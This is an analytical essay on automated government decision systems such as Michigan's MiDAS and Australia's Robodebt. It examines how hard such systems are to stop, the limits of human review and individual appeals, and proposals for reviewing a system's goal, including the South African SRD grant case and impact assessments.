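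In August 2015, 22 months after launch, the agency turned off the automatic fraud findings. By then it had about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people. Dedyaev and the Wisconsin Law Review overcount by treating all 40,000 as falsely accused. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports a 93 per cent error rate in the state's initial review, and the agency acknowledged that MiDAS, acting alone, had falsely accused about 20,000 people. Staff had played some part in another 28,000 cases. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says that reviewers had rechecked 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5 per cent. Nearly three quarters of those reversals involved averaged wages.

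### What took nine years

Turning off the automatic findings didn't stop the agency from collecting on old ones. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered it to suspend collection, but Bridge Michigan reported that days later it was still taking a quarter of a Ford worker's pay. By then it had taken more than $14,000 from him. The state settled the federal lawsuit in February 2017. The agreement mostly confirmed practices the agency had adopted since 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Later that year the legislature banned fraud findings based only on a computer-detected mismatch.

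Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a bill for 19,910 dollars, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. He and others sued for damages. An appeals court held in 2017 that they had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling for some of them in 2019. When the case returned to the Supreme Court, four of the seven justices held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim money from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights.

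A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that the 2019 ruling had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims. Claimants received more than the agency had seized from them. In a separate federal case, a court ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like these broke the law (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

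Dedyaev sums this up as one administrative decision to start the machine and nine years to stop it. The record supports a more complicated account:

| What had to change | When it changed | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fraud findings | August 2015 | A decision by the agency, under outside pressure |
| The rules for future findings | 2017 | A court settlement and a new law |
| Past findings | 2016 and 2017 | Staff reviews of about 50,000 cases |
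| Compensation | January 2024 | Two trips to the state Supreme Court and 20 million dollars |
| The software | Still in use in January 2024 | A 78-million-dollar contract for a replacement |

Starting was also slower and more expensive than Dedyaev suggests. More than three years passed between the first contract and the launch, and the system cost about 47 million dollars. Dedyaev counts only the decision to let the system find fraud by itself. That is reasonable if this was the harmful step, but it should then be compared with the decision to turn that function off, which the agency also made alone, before the federal court had ruled on the scheme. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) attributes the decision to turn it off to pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit.

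The Michigan case is therefore strong evidence that undoing a system's effects costs more than causing them. A program can issue thousands of fraud findings overnight, but someone has to open every file to find out which were wrong. The evidence that the agency couldn't stop is weaker. The incoming money and the loss of experienced staff gave it growing reasons to continue, as the test for lock-in requires, but it stopped within two years.

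### Prevented fraud and prevented homelessness

New York's labour department introduced its fraud detection system in 2020 as an emergency measure during the pandemic. It then made the system permanent, planned a replacement, and extended its use to a second programme. The department says it has prevented more than 36 billion dollars in fraud. Dedyaev reports that when auditors from the State Comptroller's office asked for evidence, the department couldn't document the figure and refused to give them the data to check it. The auditors had no power to compel disclosure. A bill to change the system passed one chamber of the legislature but never reached a vote in the other.

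Dedyaev thinks this shows how useful a figure about control can be even when nobody can verify it. It also weakens the claim that control is easier to measure. Prevented fraud is as hypothetical as prevented homelessness, because to measure it the department would have to know how many of the claims it blocked were false. If an honest claimant gave up trying to prove her identity, the department could count her claim as money saved. The difference may be that politicians and the press accept an estimate of fraud more readily than an estimate of hardship avoided.

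In 2021, Los Angeles County set up a unit that uses records from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, and offers those people help. If the model is wrong, someone gets assistance they didn't need. The system cannot impose penalties. None of Dedyaev's six features moved towards control in four years, even though conditions seemed to favour a harsher approach, since California had spent 24 billion dollars on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people kept rising.

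Dedyaev concludes that the county prevented the drift by deciding at the start that the state would pay for errors, and by submitting the programme to outside evaluation. Preliminary assessments suggest that the programme reduced homelessness substantially, but the main experimental results hadn't come out when he wrote. His measure counts only people whom the system wrongly selects. If the unit has room for 100 households and gives ten places to people who would have been fine without help, ten others may lose their homes because the model ranked them too low, and no document would record that harm.

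In Washington State, a system identifies young people leaving foster care who may need support. Its designers wrote down beforehand which kind of error they were prepared to accept. The legislature passed laws supporting the programme's aim in 2018 and 2022, and the 2022 law added money. Dedyaev contrasts these two ordinary laws with Michigan's nine years and suggests that reinforcing support can take little effort. But Washington's lawmakers were strengthening something they already wanted, so the contrast doesn't show how hard it is to end a supportive programme. A legislature can often do that by not renewing the programme's budget.

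These cases are still evidence against the claim that automated decision systems generally become harder to stop once they are deployed. The systems in Los Angeles and Michigan both linked official records to select people, but what happened to those people next differed. An agency that may later want to change course can start with a response that is easy to undo, since it is easier to stop offering someone advice than to return a year of seized wages.

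### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made Michigan's averaging mistake on a national scale. From 2016, the scheme known as Robodebt spread people's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't prove their actual earnings, often from payslips several years old, the government demanded repayment.

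A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected debts based on averages. The government kept using the method for everyone else and didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The national ombudsman also investigated that year, but focused on how officials were running the scheme rather than whether it was legal. As Redden and colleagues describe, Robodebt continued for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage, campaigning and legal challenges.

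Australia's Robodebt scheme stopped in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. The following year it agreed to refund 721 million Australian dollars to about 373,000 people. A class action added 112 million in compensation. After a royal commission revealed how much officials had known, lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million. These payments total about 1.3 billion dollars, but money can't repair all the harm. Redden and colleagues report that people lost their homes and became ill.

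Robodebt suggests how the cost of reversing a system can grow the longer it runs. The refunds averaged more than 15 million dollars for each month the scheme ran. An official who admitted the mistake in the third month would have had to explain a modest bill, but by the fourth year the bill was hundreds of millions. The government owed that money whether or not it admitted the mistake, so the right decision was always to stop at once. But for an official who hoped nobody would win a case against the scheme, admitting the mistake became less attractive every month.

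As in Michigan, a single decision stopped the practice once the government had to defend it in court. Both governments had the technical means to stop, but neither had a reason that outweighed the money and embarrassment involved until a court case or another government provided one.

### Systems that institutions have dropped

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, then studied 12 cases closely and interviewed 23 people.

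The total of 61 cases overstates how often institutions stop using systems they already depend on. In 18 cases, a government banned or suspended a technology, mostly facial recognition, before using it, as far as the researchers could tell. Another three systems never got past development, and nine ended after a pilot. The remaining 31 matter most for lock-in because institutions had put them into use before stopping them.

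Several reasons could apply to the same system:

| Reason for cancelling or pausing | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
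| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew it | 3 |

Doubts about whether the system worked came up most often, and they can arise inside an agency without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried a burglary-prediction program for four years, asked outside researchers to review it, and decided not to continue. This looks like the ordinary managerial reversal that Dedyaev didn't find in his six cases, though a trial is easier to end than a system that people's payments depend on.

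Systems in full use often faced outside pressure. Of the 31 deployed systems, 17 had faced critical press coverage, and a government review or legal challenge had helped to end 18. Contracts could add to the cost of stopping. Indiana hired a company to automate welfare applications, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover and other benefits. The company expected the state to keep to the contract although the system didn't work as promised, and the two sued each other.

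*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) exam
ines 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned, including commercial products such as chatbots. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, mostly by choice. Some acted very quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot to predict child maltreatment, and decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story about a similar tool.

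When a system's owner refused to stop it, critics had to find a court or regulator that could overrule the owner, and every such case took much longer. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement over a formula that had cut their clients' care budgets. Ending a similar system in Arkansas took three years. The state paid $460,000 to three affected people, and hundreds of others got nothing.

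Johnson and colleagues found that even among owners who gave up a system willingly, most didn't reconsider its past decisions or pay compensation. Employers, for instance, didn't look again at résumés their software had rejected. This helps explain why abandoning a system can look cheap. An owner who only turns off the software avoids most of the cost of reversing its decisions, and the people it wrongly rejected are left with the losses.

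### Why nobody knows the cancellation rate

Neither study can show how often institutions get stuck with a system, because nobody has counted all the systems they started. The 61 cancellations in the study by Redden and colleagues would be about 30 per cent of the total if the governments it covered had deployed 200 systems, but 0.3 per cent if they had deployed 20,000. Either total is possible, because most of those governments kept no public register.

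Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems, of which they counted 24 as abandoned and 16 as still running. But 24 out of 40 isn't an abandonment rate, because they chose cases to cover different fields, preferred those with plenty of public documents, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had given it up. PredPol, for example, counts as abandoned although dozens of police departments had used it and only some of them had stopped.

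The way researchers find cases also affects the reasons they report for stopping a system. News searches will find many systems that ended after bad publicity. They might miss an agency that let a disappointing tool lapse when its licence expired, which would make stopping look harder than it is. They also miss harmful systems still in use that no journalist has noticed, and those omissions make stopping look easier.

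A complete register with start dates, end dates and reasons would help, but a low cancellation rate wouldn't prove lock-in, because most of the surviving systems might work well. To test the third premise, researchers would also need to identify which surviving systems institutions had good reason to drop, and compare those with policies that staff carry out by hand.

### Dropping the tool and keeping the aim

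An institution can stop using a system without changing its goal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency still wanted to catch fraud after 2015, and employed trained staff to do it. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency advertised charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than 90 million dollars recovered. Dedyaev expects an agency to publicise results of this kind.

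State auditors also pushed the agency towards stricter enforcement. In 2016 they had criticised MiDAS for contributing to the large number of failed fraud cases. But a later audit found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time and might have missed another 840 million dollars, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. The auditors were checking whether the agency charged what the law required, and such an audit can find missing penalties without assessing whether penalties on that scale do any good.

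Pursuing fraud is still a reasonable goal, because fraud takes money from a fund meant for people who have lost their jobs. Michigan's legislature kept fraud as an offence when it banned one way of proving it. The goal's survival therefore isn't evidence of lock-in.

Occasionally an organization that stops using a system also gives up the system's goal. In 2020 British exam boards used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades to keep results in line with earlier years. After protests, the boards withdrew the adjusted grades and issued the teachers' own assessments, abandoning both the algorithm and the aim of holding grades steady. A company can also keep a product but change its target. Johnson and colleagues report that Epic rebuilt its sepsis tool with entirely different inputs and a different target after independent researchers exposed its faults.

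Michigan's unemployment agency kept using MiDAS even as its priorities changed. During the pandemic it removed fraud controls from the system, as Bridge Michigan reports, presumably to pay people faster. By 2023 it was advertising its crackdown on fraud while still running MiDAS.

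## Why correcting single decisions can leave the goal in place

Laws on automated decisions mostly rely on two safeguards: a person who reviews the computer's recommendation, and a right for the people affected to challenge the result. Both cost far less than abandoning a system and can correct serious mistakes. But each usually starts with one person's case and stops once somebody has decided it.

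Suppose the benefits office hires a perfect reviewer. With the threshold at 20, the software flags 200 claims, and the reviewer spots all 140 that contain no overpayment and keeps those payments going. The office no longer suspends anyone wrongly, but the reviewer has no reason to open the file of a tenant who has been getting too little for years, because the software didn't flag it.

### The reviewer's job

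In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases about American risk scores. Green found three approaches: restricting decisions that a computer makes alone, requiring that officials stay free to overrule the computer, and requiring that human involvement be "meaningful".

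Green objected to human oversight policies because people generally can't do the job the policies give them, and because the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can point to the human in charge and blame that person when something goes wrong. Public debate then turns to whether somebody is checking the score rather than whether the agency should be using it. Green would first require the agency to justify using the algorithm.

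The evidence for the first objection is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a US judge saw a pretrial risk score in some cases but not in others. The score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. Handing the decisions to the score, or to a language model, would have made them less accurate.

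Reviewers don't always defer to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This tendency didn't appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow their tool's scores when a technical fault had caused it to display the wrong ones.

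Conditions for reviewing decisions may be worse at work than in an experiment. Australian Public Law (2025) describes how one kind of AI can recommend the result officials reached in the most similar past cases, while another writes the reasons, leaving an overworked official with little to do but sign. The law professor Adam Samaha has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost. His defence assumes the recommendations are good, and recommendations based on past cases also carry over the goal officials were pursuing at the time.

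Studies of accuracy can't show whether reviewers protect the goal, because the researchers choose the correct answer in advance. Green and Yiling Chen came closer to testing this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials deciding on pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score improved participants' predictions but also changed how heavily they weighed risk against other aims. In the loans task, participants became more cautious, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial task, a similar shift widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent.

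The participants weren't real officials, and Virginia's judges kept being lenient with young defendants regardless of the score. Still, the experiment shows how review can fail even when the reviewer is careful. An agency may keep a human in the process to protect aims the software leaves out, but the software may lead that person to give those aims less weight.

### Citron's technological due process

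In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron proposed safeguards for both individual decisions and general rules. American agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments before making a general rule, and to give a person notice and a hearing before ruling against them.

Citron argued that software undermines both protections. Programmers can change a policy while translating it into code, without asking for public comment. The program then decides thousands of cases without leaving a record that anyone could dispute at a hearing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

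For individual cases, Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and wanted hearing officers to learn about people's tendency to trust computers. For the rules, she wanted agencies to open their code to inspection, test it, and involve the public in building it.

Citron also questioned how US courts decide whether a more thorough hearing is worth holding. They weigh what the person stands to lose, and how much the extra procedure would reduce mistakes, against the cost to the government. She thought they should also count the benefit to everyone else the program affects. Paying an expert 20,000 dollars to examine a program looks absurd in a dispute over 600 dollars, but if the same faulty rule has cost 1,000 people 600 dollars each, the examination could correct 600,000 dollars' worth of errors.

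An audit trail can allow a challenge to a single decision to change the rule behind it, but this works best when the rule departs from the law, as Colorado's did. If a legislature had wanted a harsh policy and the programmers had coded it faithfully, the audit trail would show no error. Public comment is better suited to questioning a goal because people can object to the policy as well as the code, though the agency can still keep the policy after reading their objections.

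### What a fine on Uber can change

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

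An official who approves every score doesn't satisfy the EU's rule on automated decisions, because European regulators said in 2017 that the human's involvement must be more than a token review. In 2023 the EU's top court went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber almost 825 million euros, the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the case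 began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. A reviewer might have noticed that an angry passenger had left an unfair rating, or that a supposed fraud was a fault in the app. Such checks protect people whose income depends on the app. But a reviewer who confirmed that a driver's average was too low would have had no reason to ask whether customer ratings are a good basis for taking away someone's work. The drivers complained as a group and changed how Uber treats every driver, but the violations were a lack of human review and missing information, and Uber can correct both while keeping the same target.

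### Britain's gap, and a duty to inquire

Britain relaxed its version of the rule on 5 February 2026. Organisations there can now generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under the new Article 22C, people can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

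These rights cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that they don't apply when an official makes the decision, even if AI materially influenced it. A British benefits office whose software suspended tenants' benefits by itself would owe the tenants all four safeguards. If an officer properly considered each recommendation first, the tenants would lose their rights under Article 22C, although the score, threshold and target would be the same.

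Huq proposes to fill the gap with an old duty from public law, which requires a minister to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described the duty in a case about the council of Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 Britain's education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. The newly elected council wanted to keep them, but the minister doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to help. The country's highest court ruled against the minister, who hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

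Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on a recommendation should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as look into the facts of the case. This might matter in British asylum cases, where Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) found no adequate assessment of how AI tools affected the quality of decisions or how far the tools discriminated.

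The duty could extend to a system's target. If the law requires an office to decide whether a tenant needs help, an officer who considers only whether the tenant's score is above 20 has answered the wrong question. A single officer could hardly test the model, so the office would have to do it, and the results would apply to every tenant.

Courts let an authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq thinks this standard is flexible enough for courts to require more inquiry when officials rely heavily on AI, but the legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether it is. Even if courts applied the standard strictly, they would test the system against the purpose parliament has already set.

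### The South African grant case

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to about 8 million working-age adults. Since April 2022 the regulations have required people to apply online. Software then checks each applicant against government databases and gets the total of their deposits from their bank. If the deposits in a month exceed 624 rand, the applicant gets nothing for that month. The software counts loans and money held for a relative as income.

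May (2026) describes Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother who received the grant every month until January 2023, when the agency stopped it because of the bank check. Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting anything they hadn't provided with the application, so they couldn't explain a deposit. The George Herald (2024) reported that about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals succeeded.

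In July 2023 a think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, asked a court to strike down the rules themselves. The High Court in Pretoria decided the case in January 2025. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled largely in their favour:

| Rule | Ruling |
|---|---|
| People can apply only online | Invalid; the agency's offices must also accept applications |
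| Any deposit counts as income | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
| Software checks databases and bank accounts | Both checks are invalid |
| Appeals can't include new evidence | Invalid; applicants may submit it |
| Payments stop when the year's budget runs out | Invalid |
| The threshold is 624 rand and the grant 370 | Both are invalid; the government must plan to raise them |

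A person appealing against a refusal could not obtain any of these changes, because the tribunal had to apply the regulations as they stood.

The government proposed to address many of the errors by improving the appeal process. It conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow and argued that a wider one would help anyone the checks had wrongly excluded. Twala held that this didn't justify keeping the checks, and noted that applicants would still wait a long time for an appeal. A remedy for individual errors can thus be used to defend the rule that causes them.

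Twala addressed the goal itself by comparing it with the grant's purpose, which is to support people who can't support themselves. He found that the online-only rule and the bank check served instead to hold down the number of recipients and so the cost. The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people had insufficient means but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. Twala left ministers to decide how much to raise the grant, but he held the government to a goal already written into the constitution, which gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance. Campaigners in a country without such a right would have a weaker legal basis for a similar challenge.

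The ruling is better evidence about policy than about automation. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the 2022 regulations took effect, and Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income threshold from 595 rand to 350. Another campaign group, Black Sash, challenged that cut in June 2022 and won a settlement that raised the threshold to 624 rand. So two collective challenges changed or struck down rules that millions of individual appeals had left in place.

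The later ruling has had little practical effect so far. *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reports that Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Government lawyers said that the changes could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, that the High Court had strayed into decisions about public spending, and that a process relying on staff would cause "administrative paralysis". *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications began. Her question concerns whether the original reason for the rule still applies.

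The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, 22 months after the High Court's decision. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the wait is also delaying a permanent policy to replace the grant. The social development department says its draft is ready for the cabinet, but the Treasury insisted on seeing the judgment first. The Treasury also doubts that the country can afford the new policy, so the case may not be the only reason for the delay. The government has extended the existing grant until March 2028.

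### What it takes for appeals to expose a wrong goal

Supporters of individual appeals can reply that appeals also help expose bad rules, since thousands of wrongful suspensions are unlikely to be isolated mistakes. Michigan's many failed fraud cases, for example, were a strong sign that something was wrong with the system. If agencies counted their appeals and published the results, campaigners and legislators could spot such a pattern without a lawsuit.

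The very low success rate of appeals in South Africa can mislead by suggesting that the original decisions were sound. An official in charge of appeals attributed this rate to better data checks, and told The Citizen that "even appealing may not yield positive results". At the Supreme Court of Appeal, the campaigners called a 99 per cent rejection rate a "massive red flag", according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The campaigners have the better argument, because an appeal that repeats the first check will usually repeat its mistakes. A 2021 report that they cited in the High Court suggested that the system was falsely rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Appeals can reveal errors on that scale only if the people hearing them can consider evidence that the software ignored.

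Appeal records also need to include the reasons appeals fail. The tenant in the earlier example, who lost her job on the third of the month, would lose her appeal against the benefits program because her rent was below 40 per cent of the previous month's income. The tribunal would have applied the rule correctly, and a simple count of appeal outcomes would record her case as a success for the office. If the tribunal also noted when a tenant plainly couldn't pay her rent, ten such cases a month would be evidence against the rule.

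After a tribunal rejects a decision, somebody with power over the rule behind it still has to respond. The Australian tribunal that rejected debts Robodebt had calculated by averaging income didn't publish those decisions. Publishing them would have made it harder for the government to continue the scheme quietly. Requiring the agency to explain publicly why it was keeping a rule that tribunals repeatedly rejected would have added more pressure.

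The people who appeal aren't a fair sample of the people a system affects. In a survey by the South African campaigners, 25 per cent of respondents who had never received the grant in its current form had never applied for it. On average, 70 per cent of these non-applicants were eligible in any given month. Some didn't know how to apply or had no device to apply on, while others expected a refusal, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJ SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026). By these figures, about one in six of the people who had never received the grant were eligible but hadn't applied, so they wouldn't appear in the appeal statistics.

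A rise in appeals is also becoming harder to interpret, because it may now mean only that appeals have become easier to write. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. An agency could check by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

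Even with good statistics, an office can end up pursuing the wrong goal more accurately. Suppose the benefits office publishes its results, which show that tenants have overturned 80 of its 200 suspensions. The embarrassed director raises the threshold to 60. The software now suspends only 50 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and appeals fall sharply. This doesn't help underpaid tenants, who never appealed because the office never sent them a decision to appeal against. If the office sent every tenant a yearly statement of how it calculated their payment, with a right to challenge the sum, appeals could start to reveal underpayments too.

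## Reviewing the goal itself

Even if every tenant could challenge every payment, someone would still have to decide what the benefits office should look for. A goal review is a scheduled or triggered decision on whether a system's goal and target are still the right ones, whereas an audit checks whether the system meets its existing ones.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. An auditor could confirm that the coach applied this rule consistently. A reviewer would start from the team's purpose and notice that sneaker colour does nothing to help it win. The reviewer could also ask whether winning should be a school team's main goal.

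For a review to change anything, someone must have the authority to change the goal, not just recommend a change. That person needs evidence the system didn't produce. The review also needs a date or a trigger, because people can postpone for years a review that can happen at any time. Finally, the institution must be able to afford to change course, because a director who faces a ruinous penalty for doing so will find reasons to keep the current goal.

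### Deciding before anyone knows enough

Choosing when to review a goal is hard. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol. Car makers had designed engines for it and refiners had built plants to produce it, so removing the lead meant altering both.

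Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to fix. By that standard, the benefits office should have phoned tenants before it tried suspending their benefits, and should have started with a short contract.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel starts from a different problem, that a design can suit people's values when engineers finish it but stop suiting them later. *Design for Value Change* (2021) lists several ways this can happen. A new value can emerge, an old one can become relevant to a technology, or people can change their priorities. They can also come to understand a value differently, or keep the value but translate it into different requirements. For example, if fuel bills rise sharply, "rent above 40 per cent of income" becomes a poor measure of who can't cover the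 rent, even though people still understand hardship the same way.

Van de Poel recommends designs that are robust enough to cope with such changes, flexible enough for people to use differently, or adaptable enough for engineers to alter. In a benefits office, much of this depends on what the files record. Analysts can't later find underpayments from files that record only whether an overpayment exceeded 200 euros, but they can calculate both overpayments and underpayments if the files hold the rent, the income and the correct payment.

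Values may also be unsettled from the start. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone can't settle what a vague term such as "safe" requires of a system. People can even disagree about why a term is vague. For example, a law might help tenants who "cannot cover their rent". Perhaps a correct cutoff exists and more research would find it. Perhaps different groups use the words differently and need to negotiate a shared meaning. Or perhaps keeping tenants housed and protecting public money have no common scale, so someone has to choose between them and answer for the choice. An office that mistakes a conflict of values for a gap in knowledge will commission another study instead of making a decision. The paper therefore calls for ways for affected people to object throughout a system's design and use.

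### Asking what a system is for before buying it

A goal is easiest to change before anyone has signed a contract. The official who wants a system can write down the problem, the goal and ways to meet that goal without software, and a superior can still reject the proposal. The drawback, which Collingridge identified, is that the superior knows least about what the system will do at this stage.

British ministers and their predecessors have resisted making such a step compulsory. Computer Weekly reports that when Lord Clement-Jones proposed a bill on public bodies' algorithms, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose called impact assessments before purchase "unrealistic" and an "administrative burden". The technology minister Baroness Jones thought the government's transparency standard, under which public bodies publish records of their tools, made a law unnecessary. But public bodies normally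 publish a tool's record only after they have the tool, when it is already harder to refuse.

In Australia, a system that itself makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). Officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a law to be drafted. Senate committees then examine whether the decisions involve discretion and whether the system might restrict it, in the Office's words, "by inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". Parliament can therefore debate a goal before programmers fix it in code. But withdrawing the authority later takes another law, unless the first one included an end date.

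Australia's newer proposals focus more on how agencies carry out decisions. In July 2026 the government announced a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, to be led by the Attorney-General (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and give people a right to fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026).

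Chaney presents the bill as a way to prevent another Robodebt, and The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement two of the royal commission's recommendations. Disclosure might well have exposed income averaging sooner. But the policy paper behind the bill, Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026), says its oversight provisions are meant to show that the government "is following the rules". An agency could pass that kind of audit while pursuing a goal that parliament stopped caring about long ago.

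### What impact assessments ask

An impact assessment is a written account of what a system may do to people, usually completed by the institution that wants to use it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the most detailed of the main government versions, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. They cover the reasons for automating, whether the project needs new legal authority, and how reversible its decisions are. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels.

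A department can earn up to 75 points for safeguards, and if it earns at least 60 (80 per cent), the tool deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. Only 10 of the 75 points are for consultation, so a department can earn the full deduction without consulting anyone. The instructions also tell officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk is scored the same as the lowest one.

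A high score changes who must approve the system. The April 2023 version of Canada's directive required approval from the department's most senior official at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV. Both are entitled to say that the goal is wrong. The directive required no such approval at the two lower levels.

The European Union's version is narrower. Article 27 of its AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The same applies to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", how long and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, the risks, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then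 notify a regulator. They don't have to justify the intended purpose, so an office that looks for overpayments could complete every part honestly without explaining why it doesn't look for underpayments.

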